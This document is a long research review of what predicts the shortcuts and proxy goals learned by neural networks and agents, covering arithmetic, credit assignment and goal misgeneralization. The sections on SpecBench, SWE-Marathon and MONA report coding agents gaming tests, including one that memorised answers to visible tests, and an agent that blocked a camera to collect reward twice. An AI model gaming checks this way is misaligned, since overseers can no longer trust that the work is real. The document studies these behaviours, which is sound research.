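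StateBench partly supports this. Two versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights, a transformer and a hybrid, did well on the R-trivial level. On the aperiodic level they reached only about 90 per cent accuracy, which fell as length increased, and on the general level they did no better than guessing at any length. In theory the hybrid can express every task in the benchmark, so its failure on the general level must come from what it learned. Wording also affected the results, which a forecast from the monoid alone can't account for. Models did much better on a problem when it was presented as a series of "magic numbers" hidden in text than as instructions for filling in spreadsheet cells, although the algebra was identical.

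Stronger models also did worse on the harder levels. The experimenters asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to write out the final values. All four did well on the R-trivial and aperiodic levels. On the solvable and general levels, their accuracy fell as the lists grew and was close to zero once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

The drop fits a forecast based on the four levels, but it comes one level later than expected from C-RASP. Overwriting a variable is what a memory cell does, so a model bound by C-RASP should already struggle on long lists at the aperiodic level. These models may have avoided the problem by working through the assignments in writing, or their architectures may differ from a plain transformer. The lists may also have been too short to expose the problem.

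The split between the two easier levels and the two harder ones matches a difference in sensitivity. For each problem, the experimenters measured the share of steps at which changing a variable could affect the final result. The median was 0.08 on the R-trivial and aperiodic levels, 0.76 on the solvable level and 0.75 on the general one. Within the general level, models did worse on the more sensitive problems. Many real Python functions from a code-understanding benchmark scored near the bottom of this scale and many others scored near the top, so programmers seem to write code of both kinds. A forecaster could use sensitivity as a rough guide when a program is too complicated for anyone to work out its monoid.

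## Compositional tasks, from arithmetic to large software projects

In a *compositional task*, a system must combine intermediate results to reach the answer, as in multiplying two large numbers or writing a program with many interacting parts. Most such tasks have no convenient monoid, but a forecaster can write down the steps of an algorithm that solves the task and ask whether the arrangement of those steps predicts a shortcut.

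### A graph of the steps

A *computation graph* has a node for every value that an algorithm uses or calculates, with an arrow from each value to the values calculated directly from it. A value's layer is the length of the longest chain of arrows leading to it from the input. Here is the graph for 47 × 36 by long multiplication.

| Layer | Values | Calculated from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 7, 3, 6 | The input |
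| 1 | 7 × 6 = 42, 4 × 6 = 24, 7 × 3 = 21, 4 × 3 = 12 | Pairs of digits |
| 2 | Last digit 2, carry 4 | 42 |
| 3 | 24 + 21 + 4 = 49 | Two products and the first carry |
| 4 | Middle digit 9, carry 4 | 49 |
| 5 | 12 + 4 = 16 | The last product and the second carry |
| 6 | 1692 | 16, 9 and 2 |

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed several properties of such graphs as predictors of failure. Depth is the highest layer number, here 6. Average parallelism is the number of nodes divided by the depth, here 15/6 = 2.5. Width is meant to capture how many values the algorithm has to hold at once. They also counted how often fragments of a test problem's graph had occurred in the training data.

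These properties depend on the algorithm as well as the task. The graph for parity, for example, is much shallower if the algorithm combines the bits in pairs than if it reads them in order.

The shape of a graph also doesn't show the numbers in it. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a model that computes 47 × 36 correctly but fails on 89 × 67. The graphs for the two problems have the same shape, and the difficulty measure the paper tests, the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits, is 16 for both. But the middle column adds up to 49 in the first problem and 116 in the second, so the second has a much larger carry.

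### Fragments seen in training

Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles, and a problem of choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 got 59 per cent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy on all the tasks fell towards zero as the problems grew. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on problems with deeper or wider computation graphs, even when the training data included the written steps.

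To find out why, Dziri and colleagues looked at each value in a test problem together with everything that went into calculating it. Fragments from problems the model answered correctly had appeared much more often in training than fragments from problems it got wrong. They concluded that the models were matching fragments instead of applying the algorithm. The evidence is a correlation, and common fragments may also be easier to compute. But the models' written steps support the conclusion, because on four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from training, 82.3 per cent of the correct final answers followed at least one mistake in the steps.

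A model can fail on large graphs even if it isn't using a shortcut. If it applies the right rule but makes an independent mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, it gets every step right with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With a 1 per cent error rate and 100 steps, that is about 37 per cent. Dziri and colleagues make a version of this argument themselves. A forecast based on graph size can therefore predict failure correctly without showing which rule the model learned.

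Their other predictor does identify a rule. For an output digit $Y$ and some of the input digits $X$, the relative information gain is

$$\frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so the gain is 1. The first digit of the product is strongly related to the first digits of the two numbers. Dziri and colleagues predicted that models would pick up both patterns, and found that they did. The rule for the last digit is always right, but guessing the first digit from the first digits of the inputs is a shortcut. This is a level 1 forecast that names its proxies, although the models also learned patterns that it had not listed, such as the number of zeros at the end.

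The middle digits are harder because they depend on more of the input. Counting from the right and starting at 0, digit $k$ of the answer depends on every product of digit $i$ of one number and digit $j$ of the other with $i + j \le k$. For two four-digit numbers, the last digit depends on one such product and the fourth from the right depends on ten. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reports that a model with standard fine-tuning fails to use these distant products, while a model trained to do the written steps internally succeeds. The difference came from the training method, since the task and its graph were the same.

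Wrong answers can also be partly right. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplication problems to several small language models. When small Qwen models got one of the lower digits wrong, they usually still got its parity right, for example by writing 4 instead of 8. Errors in the higher digits were more often off by one, which suggests mistakes in carrying.

Newer models have extended the limits that Dziri and colleagues found. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models now solve over 90 per cent of three-digit multiplications without writing any steps, but that even frontier models cannot solve five-digit ones this way. Models that write out their steps can also generalize much further than they did in 2023. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), an LSTM and Mamba, a newer kind of recurrent network, learned from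 worked examples of five-digit addition, with a tool for looking up earlier text. Both then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Long addition has a very deep graph, so depth is not an obstacle for every learner.

### Calculating which inputs a model can reach

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, made fragment matching something a forecaster can calculate from the training data. In their main task, a random table turns the first two symbols of the input into an intermediate symbol, and another random table combines that with the third symbol to give the answer. Suppose that, in the training data, AB and CD give the same answer whenever they are followed by the same third symbol. A learner can then treat them as interchangeable, so if it has seen the answer to ABE, it can infer the answer to CDE. An input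 is *covered* if such swaps connect it to a training example.

With 50 symbols and 10,000 training examples, a small GPT-2 model stayed at chance accuracy on inputs outside the coverage, however long it trained. On covered inputs, it did better when more shared contexts supported the swap. Coverage depends only on the data, so it provides a level 1 forecast of which inputs a model will fail on, though it doesn't predict which wrong answers the model will give.

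Chang and colleagues also proved that a learner relying on these swaps needs on the order of $n^{2.5 - 0.5/k}$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of symbols and $k \ge 2$ is the minimum number of shared contexts for each swap. They measured an exponent of 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols takes nearly five times as much data. The exponent hardly changed between models with 68 million and 1.5 billion weights. They used random tables to remove any other way to generalize, but real tasks often have regularities that could help, such as $a + b = b + a$.

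The task was much harder when the second symbol also fed directly into the second table, because that symbol then affected the answer by two routes. AB and CD might lead to the same intermediate symbol but still give different answers, so a learner could swap only pairs that shared their second symbol. The model failed to generalize fully in normal training time, even with nearly every possible combination in its training data. Writing out the intermediate symbol helped but did not solve the problem. The same difficulty might arise in the multiplication graph above, where every digit feeds into two products.

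A combination that looks new can also be equivalent to one in the training data. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of simple string functions and tested them on sequences that were not in the training data. Some different sequences have the same effect. For many strings, sorting the letters and then moving each one forward in the alphabet gives the same result as moving them first and then sorting.

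Models that gave only the final answer were right 70 per cent of the time when every test sequence of functions had an equivalent in training, and 4 per cent when none did. With random one-to-one lookup tables, no two sequences were equivalent and accuracy was zero. These models had apparently learned the overall effects of whole sequences, which is a shortcut if the designers wanted them to learn the separate functions. Models trained to write out the intermediate results did almost perfectly on new sequences of the same length, but they got worse when functions appeared in positions where they had been rare in training. One can calculate both the equivalences and the changes in position before training.

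### The order of the premises

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, found that the order in which a problem presents its steps can change the rule a model learns. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model to solve problems such as "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, what is c?" by writing only the answer. All arithmetic was modulo 23, and the training problems had up to five steps.

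When the equations always appeared in the order of the calculation, the model solved every problem of a familiar length. It also scored 99 per cent on six-step problems and nearly 90 per cent on seven-step ones. Lin and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity and found that it calculated each variable in turn and passed the result on. However, it never had to check which variable an equation used, because that was always the previous one.

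When the training equations were in random order, the model appeared to learn a different rule: ignore the variables and chain the numbers together with their signs. In the example, this gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is right. If the second equation is b = 3 − a instead, the signs of 6 and 2 have to change, so chaining no longer works. Accuracy on five-step problems fell steeply with the number of variables being subtracted:

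| Order of equations in the test | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of calculation | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| Reversed | 90% | 10% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Random | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |

The shortcut was therefore triggered by the order used during training, and changing the order at test time made little difference. A forecaster could have identified the proxy from the algebra, since addition gives the same result in any order and subtraction does not, but it would have been hard to foresee that the model would rely on it. A variable was subtracted in a quarter of the steps after the first, so about two-thirds of five-step problems contained at least one case where chaining fails. In the experiments on competing features, far fewer distinguishing cases were often enough to remove a shortcut. Because chaining fails on most of the longer training problems, it may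 be better described as the part of the task that the model learned than as a shortcut.

Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 large language models that had to answer without writing out steps. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent with no subtracted variables to about 30 per cent with two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two, the opposite of what a forecast based on depth would have predicted.

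### Learning a group one component at a time

When a task's algebra breaks down into simpler parts, mathematicians can calculate which part a network learns first. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) study tasks in which a network must combine a sequence of $k$ group elements. A group is a monoid in which every element can be undone, such as the integers 0 to 5 under addition modulo 6.

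Every finite group breaks down into components called irreducible representations. In addition modulo 6, one component records whether a number is odd or even, another records its remainder after division by 3, and a third distinguishes all six numbers. Marchetti and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with extremely small starting weights learns such components one at a time. It next learns whichever remaining component $\rho$ has the highest score,

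$$\frac{\lVert \hat{x}[\rho] \rVert^{k+1}}{(C_\rho n_\rho)^{(k-1)/2}}.$$

The numerator contains the component's strength in the numbers that encode each element for the network. In the denominator, $n_\rho$ is the component's dimension, and $C_\rho$ is 1 if real numbers are enough to describe the component and 2 if complex numbers are necessary.

Suppose the network must add five numbers modulo 6, and each number has its own on-off input. All the components have strength 1 and dimension 1. The odd-or-even component scores 1 and the others score 1/4, so for a while the network should predict only whether the sum is odd or even. This level 2 forecast describes the half-trained network's rule. A different encoding of the same task could change the order in which the network learns the components.

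For rearrangements with on-off inputs, the formula also predicts that the odd-or-even component is learned first, as it was in some of Li, Guo and Andreas's language models. But the theorem doesn't cover transformers, and not all of those models worked this way.

A two-layer network can learn the whole task if it is wide enough, but the required width grows exponentially with sequence length. In one version of the network, addition modulo 6 takes 18 hidden units for two numbers and about 17,000 for ten. Networks that were somewhat too narrow learned partial solutions that still performed well. Marchetti and colleagues also constructed a recurrent network that handles any length with a fixed width. They found signs that trained recurrent networks learn a similar solution, but did not prove that training finds this one.

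The theory assumes that the network trains on every possible sequence of the given length. It can therefore predict which parts of a task the network learns first, but not how the network handles cases absent from its training data.

### Software projects with visible and hidden tests

Large software projects are compositional because their features have to work together. Evidence about them comes from coding agents, which are language models that write and test programs over many steps. These agents search for a solution at run time while the model's weights stay fixed, so results about which solutions gradient training tends to find don't apply directly. But the search can still be biased towards programs that pass the available tests without doing what the designers wanted.

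Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 projects, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features and keep revising their programs to pass them. Hidden tests then checked combinations of those features, which the written specification also required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test used both in one query. Zhao and colleagues call the visible pass rate minus the hidden one the reward hacking gap. (Reward hacking means earning the measured reward without doing what it was meant to measure.)

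Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but the gap tended to be larger on larger projects. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). It may also be a proxy for how thoroughly the visible tests covered the project, since projects under 10,000 lines averaged about ten visible tests per thousand lines and those over 25,000 lines averaged about one. Having fewer tests per line makes unidentifiability worse because more programs can pass all of them.

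An agent may also fail to combine features because it lacks the ability. In the most common failure, the agent wrote separate code for each feature and never built the shared parts that would let the features work together. It might have taken the easiest way to pass the tests or been unable to do better. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits either explanation.

Zhao and colleagues helped separate the two by adding tests of combinations to the visible set. On one database project, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do the work once the visible tests covered it. On a C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other projects it barely changed. In those cases, the combinations were probably too hard for the agents.

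Deliberate gaming was rare, but the search could select for it. In one run on the compiler project, an agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search later replaced it with a program that stored answers to the visible tests and passed 97 per cent of them but none of the hidden ones.

The contents of a test set can indicate where a program will fail. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote another compiler under human supervision, and its developers relied on a large set of tests made up of valid programs. The compiler passed 83.3 per cent of SpecBench's hidden tests, and nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs. Someone who had inspected the original tests could have predicted this, because a compiler could pass all of them without checking for such errors.

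Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, examined 1,300 agent runs on 20 long projects for gaming. In 13.8 per cent of runs, an agent made at least one move towards getting around the tests, and in 10.2 per cent it submitted work that did so. None of these submissions earned any reward. Desai and colleagues had searched for loopholes before releasing the tasks and added several layers of checks. Their audit could miss gaming that left no trace, so the true rates may be higher.

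In a sample of 526 failed runs, agents submitted code that didn't work in 42 per cent, ran out of time in 31 per cent and tried to game the tests in 15 per cent. The gaming was concentrated in projects to rebuild existing software, so the type of task has some predictive value. But a forecast based only on the project description would give every model the same rate, and the rates differed greatly between models. On the same 20 projects, GPT-5.5 submitted work that bypassed the tests in 26 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5 per cent.

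## Delayed reward and the length of credit assignment

On a long project, an early decision may not affect the result until hundreds of steps later. Hubinger and colleagues' arguments suggest that such delays could favour proxies, because pursuing a nearer goal takes less computation than working out a distant payoff. This is hard to test because long tasks usually require an agent to remember more as well as wait longer.

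### Remembering and waiting

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, separate the two demands by defining a length for each. A task's *memory length* is the smallest number of recent observations that predict the current reward and the next observation as well as the full history does. Its *credit-assignment length* is how many steps after an action its effect on reward appears. Let $G_n(h, a)$ be the reward an agent can expect over the next $n$ steps if it takes action $a$ after history $h$ and then follows its policy. The credit-assignment length at that point is the smallest $n$ at which the best action $a^*$ is ahead of all the worse ones:

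$$c(h) = \min\{\,n : G_n(h, a^*) > G_n(h, a) \text{ for every worse action } a\,\}.$$

The length for the whole task is the largest of these values along the path of an optimal policy. If there are several optimal policies, the smallest of their results is used. Both lengths are level 1 information, although Ni and colleagues estimated them by hand and no program yet calculates them for an arbitrary task.

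In Passive T-Maze, the agent sees at the start which of two goals will give a reward, then walks down a corridor and turns towards one of them. It has to remember what it saw for the whole episode, which lasted up to 1,500 steps. But it is penalized slightly as soon as it falls behind schedule, and the final turn is rewarded immediately, so the credit-assignment length is 1. In Umbrella Length, the agent chooses at the start whether to take an umbrella and finds out only at the end, up to 100 steps later, whether it chose well. Credit assignment is therefore long, but the memory length is 1 because the current observation always contains everything relevant.

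A task can have a long memory length but need little storage. When the bits of a string arrive one at a time, computing their parity requires only one bit of storage, although the memory length is the whole string.

Transformer agents solved Passive T-Maze at every length up to 1,500 steps, while LSTM agents began to fail at 250. In Active T-Maze, Ni and colleagues moved the clue one step behind the starting point, so the agent had to begin by walking away from the goals, which is rewarded only at the end. Both kinds of agent failed this version at 250 steps. Ni and colleagues attribute the failure to credit assignment, because the transformer had remembered the clue for longer than that in Passive T-Maze and its rewards showed that it was reaching the end of the corridor. Transformers had an advantage at around 100 steps, and extra layers helped up to about that length but not at much longer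 ones.

These failures are not shortcuts, because an agent that ignores the clue and guesses earns only half the available reward on average, even in training. They are evidence that long delays stop agents from learning, but not that long delays make agents learn proxies.

Many benchmarks cannot separate the effects of memory and delay because delaying a reward usually makes it depend on something that happened many steps earlier. In Key-to-Door, for example, the agent picks up a key, spends a long time collecting apples and then needs the key to open a door, so the memory length and the credit-assignment length both equal the length of the episode. Among the tasks that Ni and colleagues list, only Umbrella Length combines a long credit-assignment length with a short memory length. Popular benchmarks such as Atari games mostly require little memory and little long-term credit assignment.

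### Long delays in easy tasks

A long delay does not always make a task hard to learn. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, analysed 155 deterministic game levels and grid worlds. They calculated the average reward that would follow each action if the agent acted at random afterwards. In 104 of the environments, always choosing the action with the highest average is optimal. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, found an optimal policy in 80 of these but in only 15 of the other 51. Predicting that PPO will succeed only where this property holds is right for 116 environments, compared with 95 for always predicting success.

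Laidlaw and colleagues generalize the property into the *effective horizon*, which is roughly how many steps ahead an agent must search exhaustively before it can evaluate the resulting positions well enough by playing randomly from them. The effective horizon can be much shorter than the delay. In Umbrella Length, only the first choice affects the final reward, so an agent could find the better choice by trying each one and acting at random afterwards. The effective horizon can be used to forecast whether an agent will succeed, but not to identify a proxy.

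*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about delay using a mathematically solvable model. An agent makes a series of movements, and most of its reward depends on whether it ends up at a target, with a small penalty for the effort of each movement. Dividing the episode into more steps did not slow learning to reach the target, but making the target smaller or adding dimensions to the space could slow it exponentially.

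The agent learned to reach the target before it learned to save effort by taking a straight path, even though the effort penalties were immediate and the target reward came at the end. Once the agent gets near the target, the error in its end position shrinks at a rate proportional to $e + g$, where $e$ is the strength of the effort penalty and $g$ is the strength of the target reward. The remaining errors in its path shrink at a rate proportional to $e$. If $e$ is 0.01 and $g$ is 1, the agent corrects its end position about 100 times faster than the rest of its path. In this model, the stronger reward shapes behaviour first, regardless of when it arrives.

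However, the model has no discounting, gives each time step its own weights and averages away all the noise in the training updates. That noise is one of the main reasons to worry about delay. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) points out that some training methods use one reward at the end of an episode to adjust every action in it. Most of those actions may have had no effect on the outcome, so the agent risks learning spurious links between actions and rewards. More training can average out accidental links, but not those that hold throughout the training distribution.

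### How nearness strengthens a signal

Most reinforcement-learning methods give less weight to later rewards. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward 10 steps away keeps $0.99^{10}$, or 90 per cent, of its weight, while one 200 steps away keeps $0.99^{200}$, or 13 per cent. A reward of 1 after 10 steps therefore counts for more than a reward of 6 after 200. *Work in Progress* (2020) argues that, because of this discounting, features that predict near-term rewards influence an agent's value estimates more, so training concentrates on them.

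Discounting gives no advantage to a nearby event that merely predicts a distant reward. Suppose that ringing a bell at step 10 leads to a prize of 1 at step 200, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. When the bell rings, the prize is worth $0.99^{190}$, or 0.148. Discounting that value over the ten steps back to the start gives 0.134, the same as discounting the prize directly over all 200 steps. The bell gains an advantage if ringing it also brings its own reward, which designers sometimes add to guide learning. A bonus of 0.2 would be worth 0.18 at the start, more than the prize, but the training objective itself then includes a reward for ringing the bell.

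A nearer event can also have a temporary advantage while the agent is still learning. *Temporal-difference learning* stores an estimated value $V(s)$ for each state $s$. After each step, it moves the value of the state just left towards the reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Suppose the agent always passes through states A, B and C and earns a reward of 1 on leaving C. If all the values start at 0, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, they develop as follows:

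| Episodes completed | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Many | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |

In this simplest version, credit moves back one step per episode, so a reward 200 steps away does not affect the first state until the 200th episode. Rewards closer to the start can shape the agent's behaviour for many episodes before then.

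*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) describes a task designed to exploit this weakness. At each position in a chain, the agent can continue for no reward or stop and immediately collect about half the reward for completing the chain. The paper predicts that agents using temporal-difference learning will settle on stopping early because credit does not reach the first position in time, and that their success will collapse as the chain gets longer. Because stopping early earns less reward in training, this would be another failure to learn the task. A longer chain also requires more correct choices, so an agent choosing at random completes a 10-step chain about once in 1,000 attempts and a 20-step chain about once in a million.

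### Valuing a predictor and pursuing it for its own sake

In the table, B ends up with a value of 0.99 although the agent earns nothing there, because the value of B is a forecast of the reward for leaving C. If that reward stopped and learning continued, the value of C would fall, followed by the value of B. The high value of B does not show that the agent pursues B for its own sake, since an agent that cared only about the final reward would also head for B on the way to it.

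*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) illustrates the same ambiguity with someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may eat them as a means to something else. The paper shows that a system that learns goals from such choices can do great harm in some environments if it mistakes a means for an end.

To distinguish the two in a trained agent, experimenters have to break the link between the predictor and the reward. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model in a grid world where it needed a key to get through a door, which it did reliably. Removing the door made the key useless, but the key still influenced the model's behaviour. The experiment did not vary the delay before reward, so it can't show that delay produced the attraction to the key.

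Animals differ in this respect even after the same training. When a lever appears shortly before food, some rats approach the lever (sign-trackers) and others approach the place where the food will arrive (goal-trackers). According to *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, both groups learn equally well that the lever predicts food. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports that sign-trackers kept approaching the lever after the food had lost its value. However, *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* notes that later work contests this finding. If the finding holds, learning that one event predicts another is not enough to make an animal pursue the first for its own sake.

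### What long-horizon success requires an agent to know

An agent might settle for a nearby proxy because it has never learned how its actions lead to distant results. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this explanation cannot apply to agents that are good at a wide range of multi-step goals. By a world model they mean a set of estimates of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem assumes that:

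- the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the agent sees the full state, receives its goal as an input and does not choose actions at random;
- for every goal made up of at most $n$ sub-goals in sequence, or of alternatives between such sequences, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible.

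Anyone who can query such an agent can then recover each probability with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose an action leads to a certain state 30 per cent of the time. One goal is for this to happen at most $k$ times in 100 attempts, and the other is for it to happen more than $k$ times. A competent agent will switch from the second goal to the first when $k$ reaches about 30, so the switching point reveals the probability.

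The bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the goal depth $n$. If $P$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the bound is 0.24 at a depth of 11, 0.075 at 101 and 0.024 at 1,001. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error shrank at the same rate even though the agents failed completely on some goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only goals it must reach on the next step, its policy need not contain any information about the probabilities, so the agent can be optimal without a world model.

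Goal depth is different from delay. "Eventually reach the far end of the maze" has a depth of 1 however many steps it takes, so a task with a single distant reward may fall outside the theorem.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose actions at random or see only part of the state, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The goals must still refer to the true states rather than to what the agent observes, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes also warns that the result might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly. Discounting favors achieving goals quickly, so the extension may not hold for agents trained with it.

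In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a suboptimal agent that bases each action only on its goal and the current state cannot stay within any fixed failure rate at all goal depths. They therefore give a separate guarantee for each transition, based only on goals that depend on that transition. With $n = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $P = 0.5$, their bound on the error is 0.064, compared with 0.24 from Richens and colleagues' formula. But their procedure for certifying a transition requires its true probability as an input. An agent can also succeed at its tasks while having a completely wrong model of transitions that those tasks don't depend on.

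Even a perfect world model doesn't determine which goal an agent pursues. In CoinRun, the same predictions would help an agent reach the coin or the end of the level. Richens and colleagues' method derives the model from the agent's policy and goal. Deriving the goal would require the policy and the model, and even then, behaviour in one environment may fit several goals. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. All these results start from a trained agent's performance, so a forecaster could not apply them before training.

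### Changing only the delay

Some experiments with people do vary delay alone. Perez and Urcelay (2025), in *Delayed rewards weaken human goal-directed actions*, had 290 participants press keys to buy shares in two fictitious companies. Feedback came immediately in one setting and after five seconds in the other. The participants then learned that one company's shares had crashed and the other's had improved. Afterwards, they bought more of the improved shares than the crashed ones in the immediate setting, but showed no clear difference in the delayed setting. The effect of delay was statistically significant in the preregistered analysis only when Perez and Urcelay pooled their three experiments (p = 0.018). They also cite an earlier experiment in which rats showed the same pattern.

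This is some evidence that delay weakens the connection between behaviour and the value of its outcome. But participants who ignored the change in value may have been acting out of habit rather than pursuing some nearer event. Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026) found in *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback* that people overweight immediate information about rewards even when its immediacy brings no benefit. That bias would favour nearby predictors, but it was found in human learners.

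The closest experiment with machines is in *MONA* (2025). An agent in a grid world earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but it can block the camera with another box, then push in both and collect the reward twice. Agents that optimized reward over only a few steps, with guidance about which moves were good in the long run, did what the designers wanted. Agents that optimized over more steps learned to block the camera. The experiment varied how far ahead the agent optimized and kept the task the same. It suggests that a focus on nearby rewards can sometimes prevent unwanted behaviour.

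No published experiment appears to have varied only the reward delay and measured which proxy an artificial agent adopted. This makes delay the least tested of the proposed predictors of shortcuts. Researchers have trained thousands of networks to test the effects of complexity and memory demands.

Such an experiment could use Hubinger and colleagues' button and lamp, with a varying number of idle steps between the press and the light. If the agent could always see whether it had pressed the button, the memory length would stay at 1. The experimenters would also have to separate delay from discounting. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9995 would give a reward 200 steps away the same weight as one 10 steps away under the original factor. After training, they could disconnect the button and let a second switch control the lamp. If delay favours proxies, agents trained with longer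 delays should press the disconnected button more often.

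## Goal misgeneralization in game-playing agents

Experiments with game-playing agents give direct evidence about which goal an agent learns when several goals earn the same reward. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. An agent that gets stuck or wanders in a new situation has also failed to generalize, but it isn't pursuing a wrong goal.

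Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published the first demonstrations in agents trained with deep reinforcement learning. They also proposed telling the two kinds of failure apart by comparing the probability of an agent's path if the agent is heading for some goal with its probability if the agent follows a fixed table of reactions to the square in front of it. They tried this on scripted paths in a small grid. The probability of being goal-directed was 99.99 per cent for paths to the place where the goal used to be and 7 per cent for paths that mostly wandered. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in their games they judged the agents' goals by watching where the agents went.

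### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in a random place, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

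A forecaster could have seen from the specification that the coin's position never varied, so a goal based on position would fit as well as one based on the coin. But at least two position-based goals fit, "move right" and "reach the end wall". To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

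The agent had two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and they were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. One training run had therefore produced two different proxies, moving right in the actor and touching the wall in the critic, so a forecaster who named a single proxy could have been right about only one part of the system. Even someone who inspected the critic after training would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

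Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that had memory. After training with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level, their agents learned to find coins anywhere in it. The result fits the forecast that a proxy weakens as more training cases distinguish it from the goal, but a forecaster could not have predicted from the specification alone that so few would be enough.

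### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each agent. Going to the exact corner no longer always earned the reward, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. A forecaster who warned only about proxies that fit the training data perfectly would have missed this shortcut.

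In another maze, the training goal was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not rely on its location. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to pass through the line to reach it. The specification shows that both "something yellow" and "a line" fit the training data, but it gives no reason to expect the agent to follow colour rather than shape.

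The specification is more helpful in the game of keys and chests. The agent collects keys, uses one to open each chest, and earns reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The test reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless. The agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although this delayed its reward.

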